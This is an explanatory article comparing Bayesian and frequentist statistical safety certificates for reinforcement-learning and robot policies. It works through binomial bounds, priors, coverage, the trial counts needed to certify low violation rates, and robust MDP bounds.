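# Bayesian and frequentist safety certificates: how conservative each is, and what each assumes

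## What Bayesian and frequentist safety certificates claim

A statistical safety certificate is a claim that a learned policy breaks a constraint no more often than a stated limit, together with a figure for how likely the claim is to be wrong. A policy is the rule a robot or software agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a program finds that rule by trial and error or from logged data. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can check line by line, so engineers write down a constraint (the arm stays out of a marked zone, the car stays on the track), run the policy many times and count the runs that break it.

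The violation rate θ is the true probability that one run of the policy breaks the constraint. No one observes θ directly, and a certificate is an inference about it from the count. Control theorists use "safety certificate" in a different sense. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the system's state whose existence proves that the system can stay inside a safe set. This definition doesn't involve test trials or an error level.

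A user who sees a robot policy complete 1,000 independent trials without a violation may ask whether its violation rate is below 0.1%. The answer involves two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. The safety limit, here 0.1%, is the highest violation rate the user will tolerate. The error level δ, often 5%, is the permitted probability that the certificate is wrong, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate in a procedure for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program or a remote interface, such as a telecom operator taking control software from several vendors. The procedure computes an upper bound on the failure probability at confidence 1 − δ and certifies the policy only if the bound is no higher than the safety limit. An episode fails if its safety cost exceeds the budget or if the policy misses its goal. Without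 the second condition, a policy that halted at once would pass as perfectly safe.

### Two claims about one set of trials

D is the data, and U(D) is an upper bound on θ computed from D. Bayesians and frequentists attach the 95% to different things.

A frequentist confidence bound satisfies, for every possible value of θ,

P( θ ≤ U(D) | θ ) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is random.

A Bayesian credible bound satisfies, for the data in hand,

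P( θ ≤ U(D) | D ) ≥ 1 − δ, where θ is random.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give both definitions in their two-sided form and explain what varies in each. For the frequentist, θ is an unknown constant and the bound varies with the data. If the same policy were put through 1,000 trials again and again, each batch would yield its own bound, and at least 95% of those bounds would lie above θ. Because θ is unknown, this must hold for every possible value of θ. The Bayesian treats the results of the one batch actually run, and therefore the bound, as fixed, and θ as uncertain. The 95% is then a degree of belief that θ lies below the bound.

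The same split appears when the unknown is larger than a single rate. Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), with states, actions, rewards or costs, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) studies how to compute a lower bound on the total reward a policy will earn when the transition probabilities are unknown and the only data is a log of past transitions. The paper notes that the Bayesian approach treats the transition probabilities as random and gives a guarantee conditional on the dataset, while the frequentist approach treats the dataset as random and gives a guarantee conditional on the true probabilities. It has a theorem of each kind, and the two guarantees look almost identical except for what they condition on.

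For the robot, a frequentist certificate means roughly that a policy with a violation rate above 0.1% would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. A Bayesian certificate means that, given these trials and one's prior beliefs, the probability that the rate is below 0.1% is at least 95%. The next section calculates whether a thousand clean trials are enough for either certificate.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

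The Bayesian statement needs a probability distribution over θ before any data come in. That is the prior, p(θ). The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data for each candidate value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies them and rescales the product so that it adds up to one:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The result is the posterior, and a credible bound is a point with 1 − δ of the posterior below it.

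Suppose the robot has done only ten trials, all without a violation, and the prior is uniform, so every violation rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability that a policy with violation rate θ completes all ten trials without a violation, which is (1 − θ)^10. The posterior density is 11(1 − θ)^10, or Beta(1, 11). Its mean is 1/12, about 8%, down from 50% before the trials, and 95% of its probability lies below 23.8%. Robotics papers now report real trials this way. For example, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts from the uniform prior and, after s successes in n rollouts, plots the posterior Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) for the success rate.

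Haußmann and colleagues illustrate Bayesian updating with a Beta(2, 2) prior, which peaks gently at 50%. With that prior, the same ten clean trials give a 95% credible bound of 31.6%. Both bounds are calculated correctly. They differ because the priors differ, and ten trials are too few to outweigh either prior.

Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree more closely as data accumulate. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is right and some regularity conditions hold, the influence of the prior vanishes in the limit and credible and confidence intervals coincide. Haußmann and colleagues illustrate this with an event of probability 0.35, where the posterior stays close to the prior after one observation and matches the large-sample curve after 10,000. The result is harder to rely on in safety testing, because violations can be rare. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a thousand trials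 produce only one violation on average, so the prior still has considerable influence.

### Coverage and conservatism

Coverage is how often a bound is correct over repeated datasets when the true value stays fixed. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), who were setting limits on rare processes in particle physics, stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of any single limit, and that it can depend on the true value. Coverage is a frequentist idea, but it can also be computed for a Bayesian bound.

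With ten trials, the uniform-prior bound misses the frequentist standard at some true violation rates, though not by much. If the true rate is below 23.8%, every possible outcome of the ten trials gives a bound above it, so coverage is 100%. If the true rate is just above 23.8%, the bound fails whenever the ten trials have no violations, which happens 6.6% of the time, so coverage falls to 93.4%. Coverage jumps because violations come in whole numbers. Heinrich and colleagues point out that with count data, the coverage of most methods rises and falls as the true rate changes, so a method that never falls short of 95% has to exceed it at some rates.

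Conservatism can mean that excess, or it can mean how far a bound lies on the safe side of the truth. Frequentists regard coverage below the stated level as a serious defect and coverage above it as tolerable. This standard is easy to abuse, because a bound of 100% on the violation rate is always right. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes the same point about robot trials, where the interval from 0 to 1 meets any confidence guarantee but offers little insight. A useful bound must also be tight, and tightening it with more real-world trials costs money.

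### Right on average over the prior

A credible bound has its own coverage guarantee, which holds on average over the prior. Suppose the true violation rates θ of many policies follow the prior exactly, and an engineer runs trials on each policy and computes a credible bound from the results. Over many policies, the fraction of bounds that are correct will be close to the stated credibility level.

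Sort the cases by dataset. Among all the policies that happened to produce a particular D, the true rates follow the posterior given D, because that is what the posterior is. A fraction 1 − δ of them therefore lie below U(D). This holds for every D, so it holds overall. But one can also sort the same cases by the true θ, and then the overall success rate is the coverage at each θ, weighted by the prior. In symbols,

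∫ Cover(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫ P( θ ≤ U(D) | D ) p(D) dD = 1 − δ.

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove this in four lines by swapping the order of integration, and Heinrich and colleagues prove it for count data. The proof assumes the likelihood is correct, and the average is over the prior used in the calculation.

The equation fixes the average of Cover(θ) but not its individual values. Harris and Breheny's example is a single measurement with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and a normal prior for θ centred on 0, also with standard deviation 1. The coverage of their 80% credible interval, averaged over the prior, is exactly 80%. Coverage is higher than that for values of θ near the centre of the prior and lower for values far from it. It is 93% when θ is 0, 43% when θ is 2, and 12% when θ is 3.

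Someone certifying one robot has a single θ and can't know whether it is an unusual one. Heinrich and colleagues warn that in some problems a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage for some true values. But in the simplest version of their own problem (a Poisson count, no background, a flat prior), the 90% Bayesian upper limit is the same as the frequentist one and covers at least 90% of the time at every true rate.

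*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) checks this by simulation for a method of estimating a quantity from a few human labels and many automatic ones. The first run used 1,000 synthetic datasets, each with a different plausible truth, and about 5% of the 95% intervals missed, which meets the Bayesian standard. The second run took 20 of the truths that the intervals had missed and generated 1,000 new datasets for each. If the misses had come from truths to which the prior gives too little weight, the intervals for those 20 should have kept missing too often. They missed 4.49% of the time overall, and none of the 20 truths had more than 54 misses in 1,000, so the first-run misses appear to be due to chance. A safety engineer would want to see the second experiment, because the first cannot distinguish a bound that is reliable for all policies from one that is very reliable for common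 policies but useless for rare ones.

### What a wrong bound costs

A safe policy can fail certification if the bound on its cost is too loose. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies for fifteen simulated control tasks, then ran 2,000 fresh episodes of each to bound its expected safety cost. The measured average cost was within budget on twelve tasks, but the bound certified only ten of them. On one of the other two, a driving task with a budget of 25, the average cost was 18.4 and the bound for the worst training run was 26.1. Petrik and Russell consider even a poor guarantee useful, because the people in charge then know to collect more data or keep the policy they already have. But they also judge that standard frequentist constructions for MDPs give solutions "too conservative to be practical".

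A loose bound does more harm when an algorithm uses it to choose what to try next. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning robots and medical devices, tries a new setting only if a lower bound on that setting's performance exceeds a safety threshold. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) observe that the usual frequentist bounds can be so wide that no new setting ever meets this condition and exploration stops. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had dealt with this by replacing the proven bound with a tighter rule of thumb, which removed the safety guarantee that was the reason for using the algorithm.

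A bound that is tighter than the evidence allows lets unsafe policies through. This error is harder to notice than an overly conservative bound, because a refused certificate frustrates someone immediately, while a false certificate looks the same as a true one until the robot has a collision.

### The argument of principle

Bayarri and Berger (2004) wrote in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* that statisticians had debated the two schools for nearly a century and should continue, although the dispute over methods had largely subsided. For safety certificates, the two schools disagree about whom the certificate is for.

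The argument for Bayesian certificates is that people want to know whether this robot is safe given these trials, and a confidence bound does not address that question. Its 95% describes the procedure before the data arrive. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of applying that number to the particular interval obtained. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, studies find this mistake in every population they examined, including people with long experience. Sometimes the data show that the 95% no longer applies. Heinrich and colleagues mention frequentist constructions that have correct coverage but occasionally return an empty interval, which cannot contain the true value, or one that spans the whole physically possible range,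 which must contain it.

Haroon and Fleming give a clearer example from safe reinforcement learning. Their main certificate concerns training data. It uses 200 labelled trajectories to test, at δ = 10%, whether at most a quarter of a selected training set is unsafe. On a simulated navigation task named PointGoal2, the test granted a certificate in about 5% of repeated samples, and every one of those certificates was false. The guarantee still held, because it limits only the probability that the test grants a false certificate, which was 4.7%, and not the probability that a certificate is false once granted. Similarly, if every vendor submitted a policy slightly worse than a regulator's limit, few would pass, and all that passed would be unsafe. Judging how far to trust a granted certificate therefore requires a prior, meaning some idea of how good the candidates were before the test.

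A frequentist can accept all of this and still ask where the prior comes from. Haroon and Fleming also tried a quick posterior estimate of the chance that a certified selection was out of specification, which averaged 4% when the true figure was 43%. Their test certifies exactly when the sample looks cleaner than the pool it came from, and the posterior estimate did not correct for this. The blog post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) says that Bayesian inferences have the right frequencies automatically, but this holds only when averaging over the assumed prior and data distributions. A fixed task, or a vendor's choice of which policies to submit, need not match the assumed prior.

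The frequentist guarantee holds for each θ separately, so it doesn't depend on how the policies being tested were selected. A regulator testing at δ = 5% will pass any given unsafe policy at most 5% of the time, however the vendor came by it. This matters most when the parties do not trust one another. From the same thousand trials, a vendor whose prior puts most of its weight on tiny violation rates can reach a credible bound below 0.1% more easily than a sceptical auditor can, and the trials alone may be too few to settle whose prior was better. A confidence bound avoids that dispute because it needs no prior, but the parties still have to agree on how the trials were run. GS and colleagues need every episode to be an independent draw from the same distribution, so they reset the simulator to a fresh random state each time, which is much harder to guarantee with a physical robot.

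## Bounding a violation rate from test trials

A thousand clean trials are too few to certify a violation rate below 0.1% without substantial outside evidence. A policy with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would complete 1,000 independent trials without a violation 36.8% of the time, because 0.999 to the power 1,000 is 0.368. Common methods for computing a 95% upper bound from such a record give results from 0.03% to 3.9%. The bounds differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and about half of that difference is unrelated to priors.

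All the methods start from n independent trials with k violations, where every trial has the same violation rate θ. The count k then follows the binomial distribution,

P(k | θ) = C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials contain the violations.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's bound ignores most of this structure. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, first published in 1963, limited the probability that a sum of independent quantities strays far from its expected value, using only the lowest and highest values that each quantity can take. A trial scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the inequality becomes

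P( k/n ≤ θ − t | θ ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the upper bound

U = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 clean trials and δ = 5%, U is 3.9%. The formula adds the same 3.9 percentage points to the observed violation rate, however many violations occur. That is tolerable in the middle of the range. After 500 violations in 1,000 trials, the formula gives 53.9% and an exact calculation gives 52.7%. Near zero, the bound is far too loose, because the results of a policy that rarely breaks the constraint hardly vary from trial to trial, but the inequality must also hold for results that split evenly between 0 and 1. A policy with a violation rate of 3.9% would complete 1,000 clean trials with a probability of about 7 × 10^−18, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5% on that probability.

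People still use Hoeffding's inequality because it works for rewards and costs, whose distributions are unknown. GS and colleagues use it for average reward and cost, and use the exact method of the next subsection for failures. On a simulated navigation task, they ran 10,000 episodes of the one policy that passed their 5% failure limit. It failed in 2.87% of episodes, with an exact upper bound of 3.28%. Its average safety cost was 29.3, with an upper bound of 44.3, and its average reward was 21.7, with a lower bound of −278. The formula implies that they assumed an episode's reward could vary over a range of about 20,000, which makes the reward bound too loose to tell readers much about performance.

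### The exact bound

Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution itself. For each candidate rate, the method computes how probable a count of k or lower would be, and U is the rate at which that probability has fallen to δ:

Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

With no violations, only the first term remains, so (1 − U)^n = δ and U = 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 1,000 clean trials give U = 0.30%. For large n, the 95% bound is approximately (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the Rule of Three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces it to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.

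The guarantee follows from how the bound is constructed. For any true violation rate θ, the bound falls below θ only when the observed count k is so low that the probability of k or fewer violations is under δ. The probability of getting any such count is therefore also under δ. Because counts are whole numbers, the chance of error is usually well below δ. For example, at θ = 0.2%, every possible result of 1,000 trials gives a bound above 0.2%, so coverage is 100%.

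The method has been criticized for this surplus. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. When a safety test finds no violations, however, Clopper–Pearson needs no more trials than the frequentist guarantee requires. Suppose a rule certifies a policy's violation rate as below 0.1% after n clean trials. A policy with a rate of exactly 0.1% passes with probability at least 0.999^n, which does not fall to 5% until n reaches 2,995. Any rule that uses only pass/fail results and keeps the guarantee therefore needs at least 2,995 trials to certify 0.1%, which is exactly the number Clopper–Pearson needs.

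The only way to avoid this is to add a random number. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a bound that tightens Clopper–Pearson by adding a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 to the success count. In the running example, such a bound would fall between 0 and 0.30%, depending on the draw. Two auditors with identical trial records could then reach opposite verdicts, which is hard to defend to a regulator.

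### A prior as extra trials

With a Beta(a, b) prior on the violation rate, the posterior after k violations in n trials is Beta(k + a, n − k + b). The credible bound is the 1 − δ quantile of this posterior, so the violation rate is below the bound with posterior probability 1 − δ.

The exact bound has the same form. If we draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the count below θ follows the binomial distribution with rate θ, just as the number of violations does. This count is k or lower exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is above θ. That number follows Beta(k + 1, n − k), so the rate at which a count of k or lower has probability δ is the 1 − δ quantile of that distribution.

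Matching the two expressions gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is numerically equal to a credible bound under the prior Beta(1, 0). This prior is improper, meaning it isn't a real probability distribution, because its density is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which has infinite area near θ = 1. It acts like a belief that the policy always breaks the constraint, but one so weak that a single trial without a violation turns it into the uniform distribution. The exact lower bound corresponds to a different prior, Beta(0, 1), so no single prior gives both ends of a two-sided exact interval.

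In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) treats the parameters of a Beta(a, b) prior as extra observations added to the data. For safety tests, it is especially convenient to count these from Beta(1, 0), because the prior then gives the same bound as Clopper–Pearson would with a − 1 more violations and b more clean trials. The table applies this to the running example. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is a standard default whose density rises steeply towards 0 and 1.

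| Method | Equivalent change to the data | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | – | 3.9% | about 1.5 million |
| Clopper–Pearson, or Beta(1, 0) prior | none | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 1 more clean trial | 0.30% | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | half a violation fewer, half a clean trial more | 0.19% | 1,920 |
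| Informative prior, Beta(1, 9000) | 9,000 more clean trials | 0.03% | 0 |

The thousand trials certify a violation rate below 0.1% only with the informative prior. The posterior probability that the rate is below 0.1% is 63% with the uniform prior and 84% with the Jeffreys prior, short of the required 95%.

The zero in the last row is correct because Beta(1, 9000) gives a 99.99% probability to rates below 0.1% before any trials. The prior alone has a 95% bound of 0.033%, and the thousand real trials lower it to 0.030%, so an engineer who presents this result as the outcome of testing is mostly presenting the prior.

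After 1,000 clean trials, a Beta(1, b) prior brings the bound below 0.1% only if b is at least 1,995. The user therefore has to believe that the evidence from outside the test (simulator runs, earlier software versions, similar robots) is worth about 2,000 clean trials of this policy on this robot. If that evidence is 9,000 clean simulator runs and the user counts each as a tenth of a real trial, b is 900 and the bound is 0.16%, which is too high. The conversion rate is also hard to justify. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* studies how to combine many simulated runs with a few real ones without assuming the simulator is accurate.

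### Where the gap comes from

The Hoeffding bound is 129 times the bound under the informative prior. It is 12.9 times the Clopper–Pearson bound, although both are frequentist bounds that use the same data and give the same guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 10 times the bound under the informative prior, because the prior adds imagined trials to the 1,000 real ones, for a total of 10,000. On a log scale, a little over half of the gap comes from Hoeffding's looser inequality and the rest from prior information.

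The uniform prior has almost no effect, since its bound is only 0.1% smaller in relative terms than the exact binomial bound. A frequentist who uses the binomial distribution therefore gets the same thirteenfold improvement over the Hoeffding bound. Readers who compare only the uniform-prior and Hoeffding bounds may wrongly credit that improvement to Bayesian reasoning.

The Jeffreys bound is harder to classify because it is about a third lower than the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound, even though its prior uses no evidence about robots. Brown and colleagues point out that the Jeffreys upper limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit calculated with half a violation subtracted from the count. If the tests produced no violations, the count becomes minus one half. Subtracting half a violation is a reasonable correction for counts being whole numbers when there are dozens of violations, but when there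 are none, it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two bounds.

So two priors that are both meant to express ignorance give results that differ by a factor of 1.56, enough to change how many trials a company has to pay for. Tuyl and colleagues found that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the Rule of Three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to abandon noninformative priors. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and reporting the whole posterior, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions if someone later treats it as a best estimate. This advice suits an operator deciding whether to deploy its own robot. A vendor that has to persuade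 an auditor should also state b, so that the auditor knows how many imagined trials the certificate contains.

### When a weak prior covers too little

The Jeffreys bound's coverage, the probability that the bound is at least as high as the true violation rate, can fall below the stated 95%. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%. A policy with that rate completes 1,000 trials without a violation 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then 0.19%, just below the true rate. A single violation raises the bound to 0.39%, so the bound is wrong only after a clean record, and its coverage is 86.5%. Coverage is lowest, at 85.3%, for rates just above 0.19%, and it returns to 95% at 0.30%, the exact bound for a clean record.

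The shortfall also affects certification decisions. An auditor using the Jeffreys prior would certify a violation rate of at most 0.1% after 1,920 clean trials. A policy with a rate of exactly 0.1% passes that test 14.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as a 5% error level allows. The uniform prior's shortfall near the bound is much smaller, under 0.02 percentage points after a thousand clean trials, because the prior is equivalent to only one extra clean trial.

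Brown and colleagues knew about this dip. They recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples because its coverage, averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%, is very close to the stated level. But they also describe a modified version that removes the "downward spikes" in coverage near 0 and 1. When there are zero violations, it replaces the Bayesian Jeffreys upper limit with the exact frequentist one, the Clopper–Pearson limit.

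Statisticians disagree about whether average coverage is good enough. Thulin reports that many prefer it to minimum coverage, partly because the minimum often occurs at extreme rates that nobody cares about, and partly because minimum guarantees are only approximate when the data model is approximate. Thulin calculated that the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval has a minimum coverage of only about 88% for 250 trials and rates between 1% and 99%, and that neither it nor the popular Wilson interval reaches a minimum of 94% even at 2,000 trials. Thulin notes that these failures usually occur near 0 and 1 and may not matter to people interested in other rates, but safety engineers are interested in the rates near 0.

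Raising the credibility level does not recover the advantage either. When Thulin widened Jeffreys intervals until their minimum coverage reached 95%, Clopper–Pearson needed 186 fewer observations to reach the same expected width in an example with a rate of 50%. In Thulin's one-sided comparison, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is on average about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than the Jeffreys bound. At n = 1,000 this difference is 0.05 percentage points, which is negligible for a policy that fails 10% of the time but is half of a 0.1% limit.

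Two-sided credible intervals also fail when the true violation rate is zero. After 1,000 clean trials, the central 95% interval under a uniform prior runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%, so it always excludes the true rate of a policy that never breaks the constraint. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) reports this kind of zero coverage for Bayesian intervals, although it also finds that the Jeffreys interval's coverage is closest to the stated level on average. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit, so it can use a one-sided bound, which avoids the problem.

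### What 2,995 clean trials buy

A test that requires 2,995 trials without a violation is hard to pass. A policy with a violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, and a policy with a tenth of the limit's rate passes 74% of the time. If the tester plans to allow one violation, the test requires 4,742 trials. GS and colleagues tabulate the same effect for a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence. Their test requires 45 episodes if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail, because a policy close to the limit is hard to distinguish from one just over it.

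One suggested way to save effort is to add episodes only while certification still looks feasible, but this breaks the guarantee of the plain Clopper–Pearson formula. Suppose an auditor runs 2,995 trials and passes the policy if there are no violations, and otherwise extends the test to 4,742 trials and passes it if there has been only one violation in total. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% then has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time, although each calculation on its own allows a 5% error rate. To check results along the way, the auditor has to fix the schedule in advance and split the 5% among the looks, or use a sequential test, which is designed for early stopping. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping plan, but the frequentist error rate of a rule based on it still rises with every extra look.

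Testing under several conditions also increases the number of trials needed, though by less. GS and colleagues evaluate each policy at nine settings of sensor and actuator noise and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of claims so that all of them hold with probability 1 − δ. In the running example, nine conditions would raise the requirement from 2,995 to 5,191 clean trials per condition. Simulation makes this many trials practical. With 10,000 episodes per setting, one of their policies had no safety violations under nominal conditions, and its corrected bound was 0.04% at 90% confidence. Another failed in 4.60% of episodes, within the 5% limit, but the procedure rejected it because its bound was 5.10%.

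### Intervals in robot evaluation

Physical robot evaluations are far smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition, or 200 in simulation. The order is randomised, and the evaluators don't know which policy is running. The team plots Beta posteriors instead of confidence intervals. *Memory Without Curation* follows the same reporting protocol. If the protocol were used for safety, 50 trials without a violation would bound the violation rate at 5.8%, and 200 would bound it at 1.5%. According to the survey, the team did not derive its trial counts from a target precision.

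Other groups report the Wilson score interval. It approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one, but computes the spread at each candidate rate, whereas the textbook interval computes it at the observed rate. After a clean record, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at zero. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on generating robot policies automatically, gives Wilson intervals for ten trials per method and task. For 0 out of 10, the interval runs from 0 to 28%, while the exact interval would reach 31%. *VoLo* (2026), on long manipulation tasks, uses 42 trials per system and claims no difference between its three variants on the real robot because their intervals overlap heavily. For 1,000 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.27%, slightly below the exact 0.30%, and its coverage falls to about 93% when the true rate is just above 0.27%.

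When a proof depends on the interval, authors tend to return to the exact Clopper–Pearson method. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds a shield, a filter that stops an agent from taking actions that might lead to an unsafe state. The agent's perception is unreliable, so the authors use counts to estimate how often it reports each observation in each state. Their theorem requires the resulting set of perception models to contain the true one with a stated probability, so they chose Clopper–Pearson over Wilson and accepted the wider intervals. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds to confirm that a team that communicates less does at most five percentage points worse than one that shares everything. It runs both teams on the same scenarios and bounds the probability that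 only one of them succeeds.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the main argument for preferring Wilson or Bayesian intervals in small AI evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Wilson intervals and uniform-prior credible intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

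The case against the textbook interval is convincing, but the evidence for the Bayesian interval is weaker than it looks. The simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that the interval assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones, but this is weak support because the textbook intervals perform poorly. The main experiment also has little bearing on policies that are nearly always safe, since only 1% of uniformly drawn violation rates lie below 1%.

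Robot researchers have put much of their effort into reducing the number of trials needed. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, and reports a sequential test that reduces trials by up to 32%. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks several policies at once, reports savings of up to 50% over existing rigorous methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials with graded scores established a difference that took 80 pass/fail trials. These savings apply to comparing policies and do not lower the 2,995 clean trials needed for an absolute limit of 0.1%, because that figure applies to every pass/fail method. Graded measurements, such as how close the arm came to the marked zone, could reduce it only with an added assumption about how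 near misses relate to actual violations.

All of these calculations also assume that the trials are independent and share one violation rate. *Memory Without Curation* pools results across tasks for its summary plots and notes that this treats different tasks as interchangeable. A thousand clean trials spread evenly over ten tasks support a bound of 0.30% for an equal mix of the ten, but only 3.0% for any single task. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated through a shared setup, operator or continuous run. In the extreme case where all trials in a session have the same outcome, a thousand trials from 100 sessions give only 100 independent results, and the exact bound is again 3.0%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, the only interval with correct coverage at all sizes was a Bayesian one whose model included the grouping. Intervals that treated the questions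 as independent, including a Bayesian one, had coverage that was too low.

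## Bounds from uncertain transition probabilities

The robot's thousand clean trials bound the violation rate only for the policy that ran in them. If engineers change the policy, that bound no longer applies, but the log still records how the robot and its surroundings responded to each action. Engineers can use the log to estimate the transition probabilities of an MDP, then calculate how any policy would perform in it, including one that has never run. The estimates contain errors, so a bound has to allow for every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data. The standard frequentist method gives very loose bounds, mainly because it guarantees much more than anyone needs.

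### The worst model in an ambiguity set

A robust MDP replaces each estimated distribution over next states with an ambiguity set. In a common form, the set for state s and action a contains every distribution p that lies within a radius ψ of the estimate p̄:

Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ, summing over the next states s′.

The sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common.

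The bound is the return of the policy in the worst model that the sets allow. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the calculation as a game between an agent, who picks actions, and an adversary called nature, who picks transition probabilities from the sets. Robust value iteration solves the game by starting from a guess of each state's value v(s) and repeating the update

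v(s) ← max over a of min over p of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ],

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For an L1 set the minimum is easy to find. Sort the next states by value, add ψ/2 to the probability of the worst one, and take the same amount from the best one, continuing with the second best if the first runs out. An upper bound on cumulative cost comes from the same update with costs in place of rewards and the most expensive model in place of the worst-paying one.

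If every set contains the true distribution, the real system can't be worse than the worst model, so the calculated return is a lower bound on the true one. This holds for all policies at once, so engineers can search for the best policy after seeing the data, and the bound still applies to the one they choose. The binomial bound of the previous section doesn't account for this selection, so engineers who pick the policy with the cleanest record out of many have to test it again.

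The update treats each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. Even if a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability everywhere, a rectangular set allows that probability to be higher where slipping does the most harm. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 55 if an adversary picks the probability after seeing the action, and 75 if the adversary has to pick first. Researchers accept the weaker guarantee because the alternative is usually intractable. With convex sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time under rectangularity and is NP-hard without it.

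### The Hoeffding radius

The radius has to be large enough for the sets to contain the truth. Petrik and Russell use the standard frequentist choice, which they derive from Hoeffding's inequality:

ψ = √( (2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ) ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of logged transitions from the state–action pair in question.

Their worked example has three states and one action. The log holds ten transitions from the first state: three back to itself, two to the second state and five to the third. The estimate is therefore (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which happens to equal the true distribution. At δ = 10%, the radius is 1.05 out of a possible 2. A set that large includes a distribution in which the third state never follows and one in which it always does. If reaching the third state is worth 1 and reaching the others is worth 0, the guaranteed value is 0, the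 same as with no data.

The factor 2^S appears because the proof bounds the estimation error for every subset of next states. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in probability that they give to any such subset. For one subset, each transition either lands in it or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ψ/2 to exp(−nψ²/2). The proof then uses the union bound, adding up the chances of failure over about 2^S subsets for each of the SA state–action pairs, and sets the total equal to δ.

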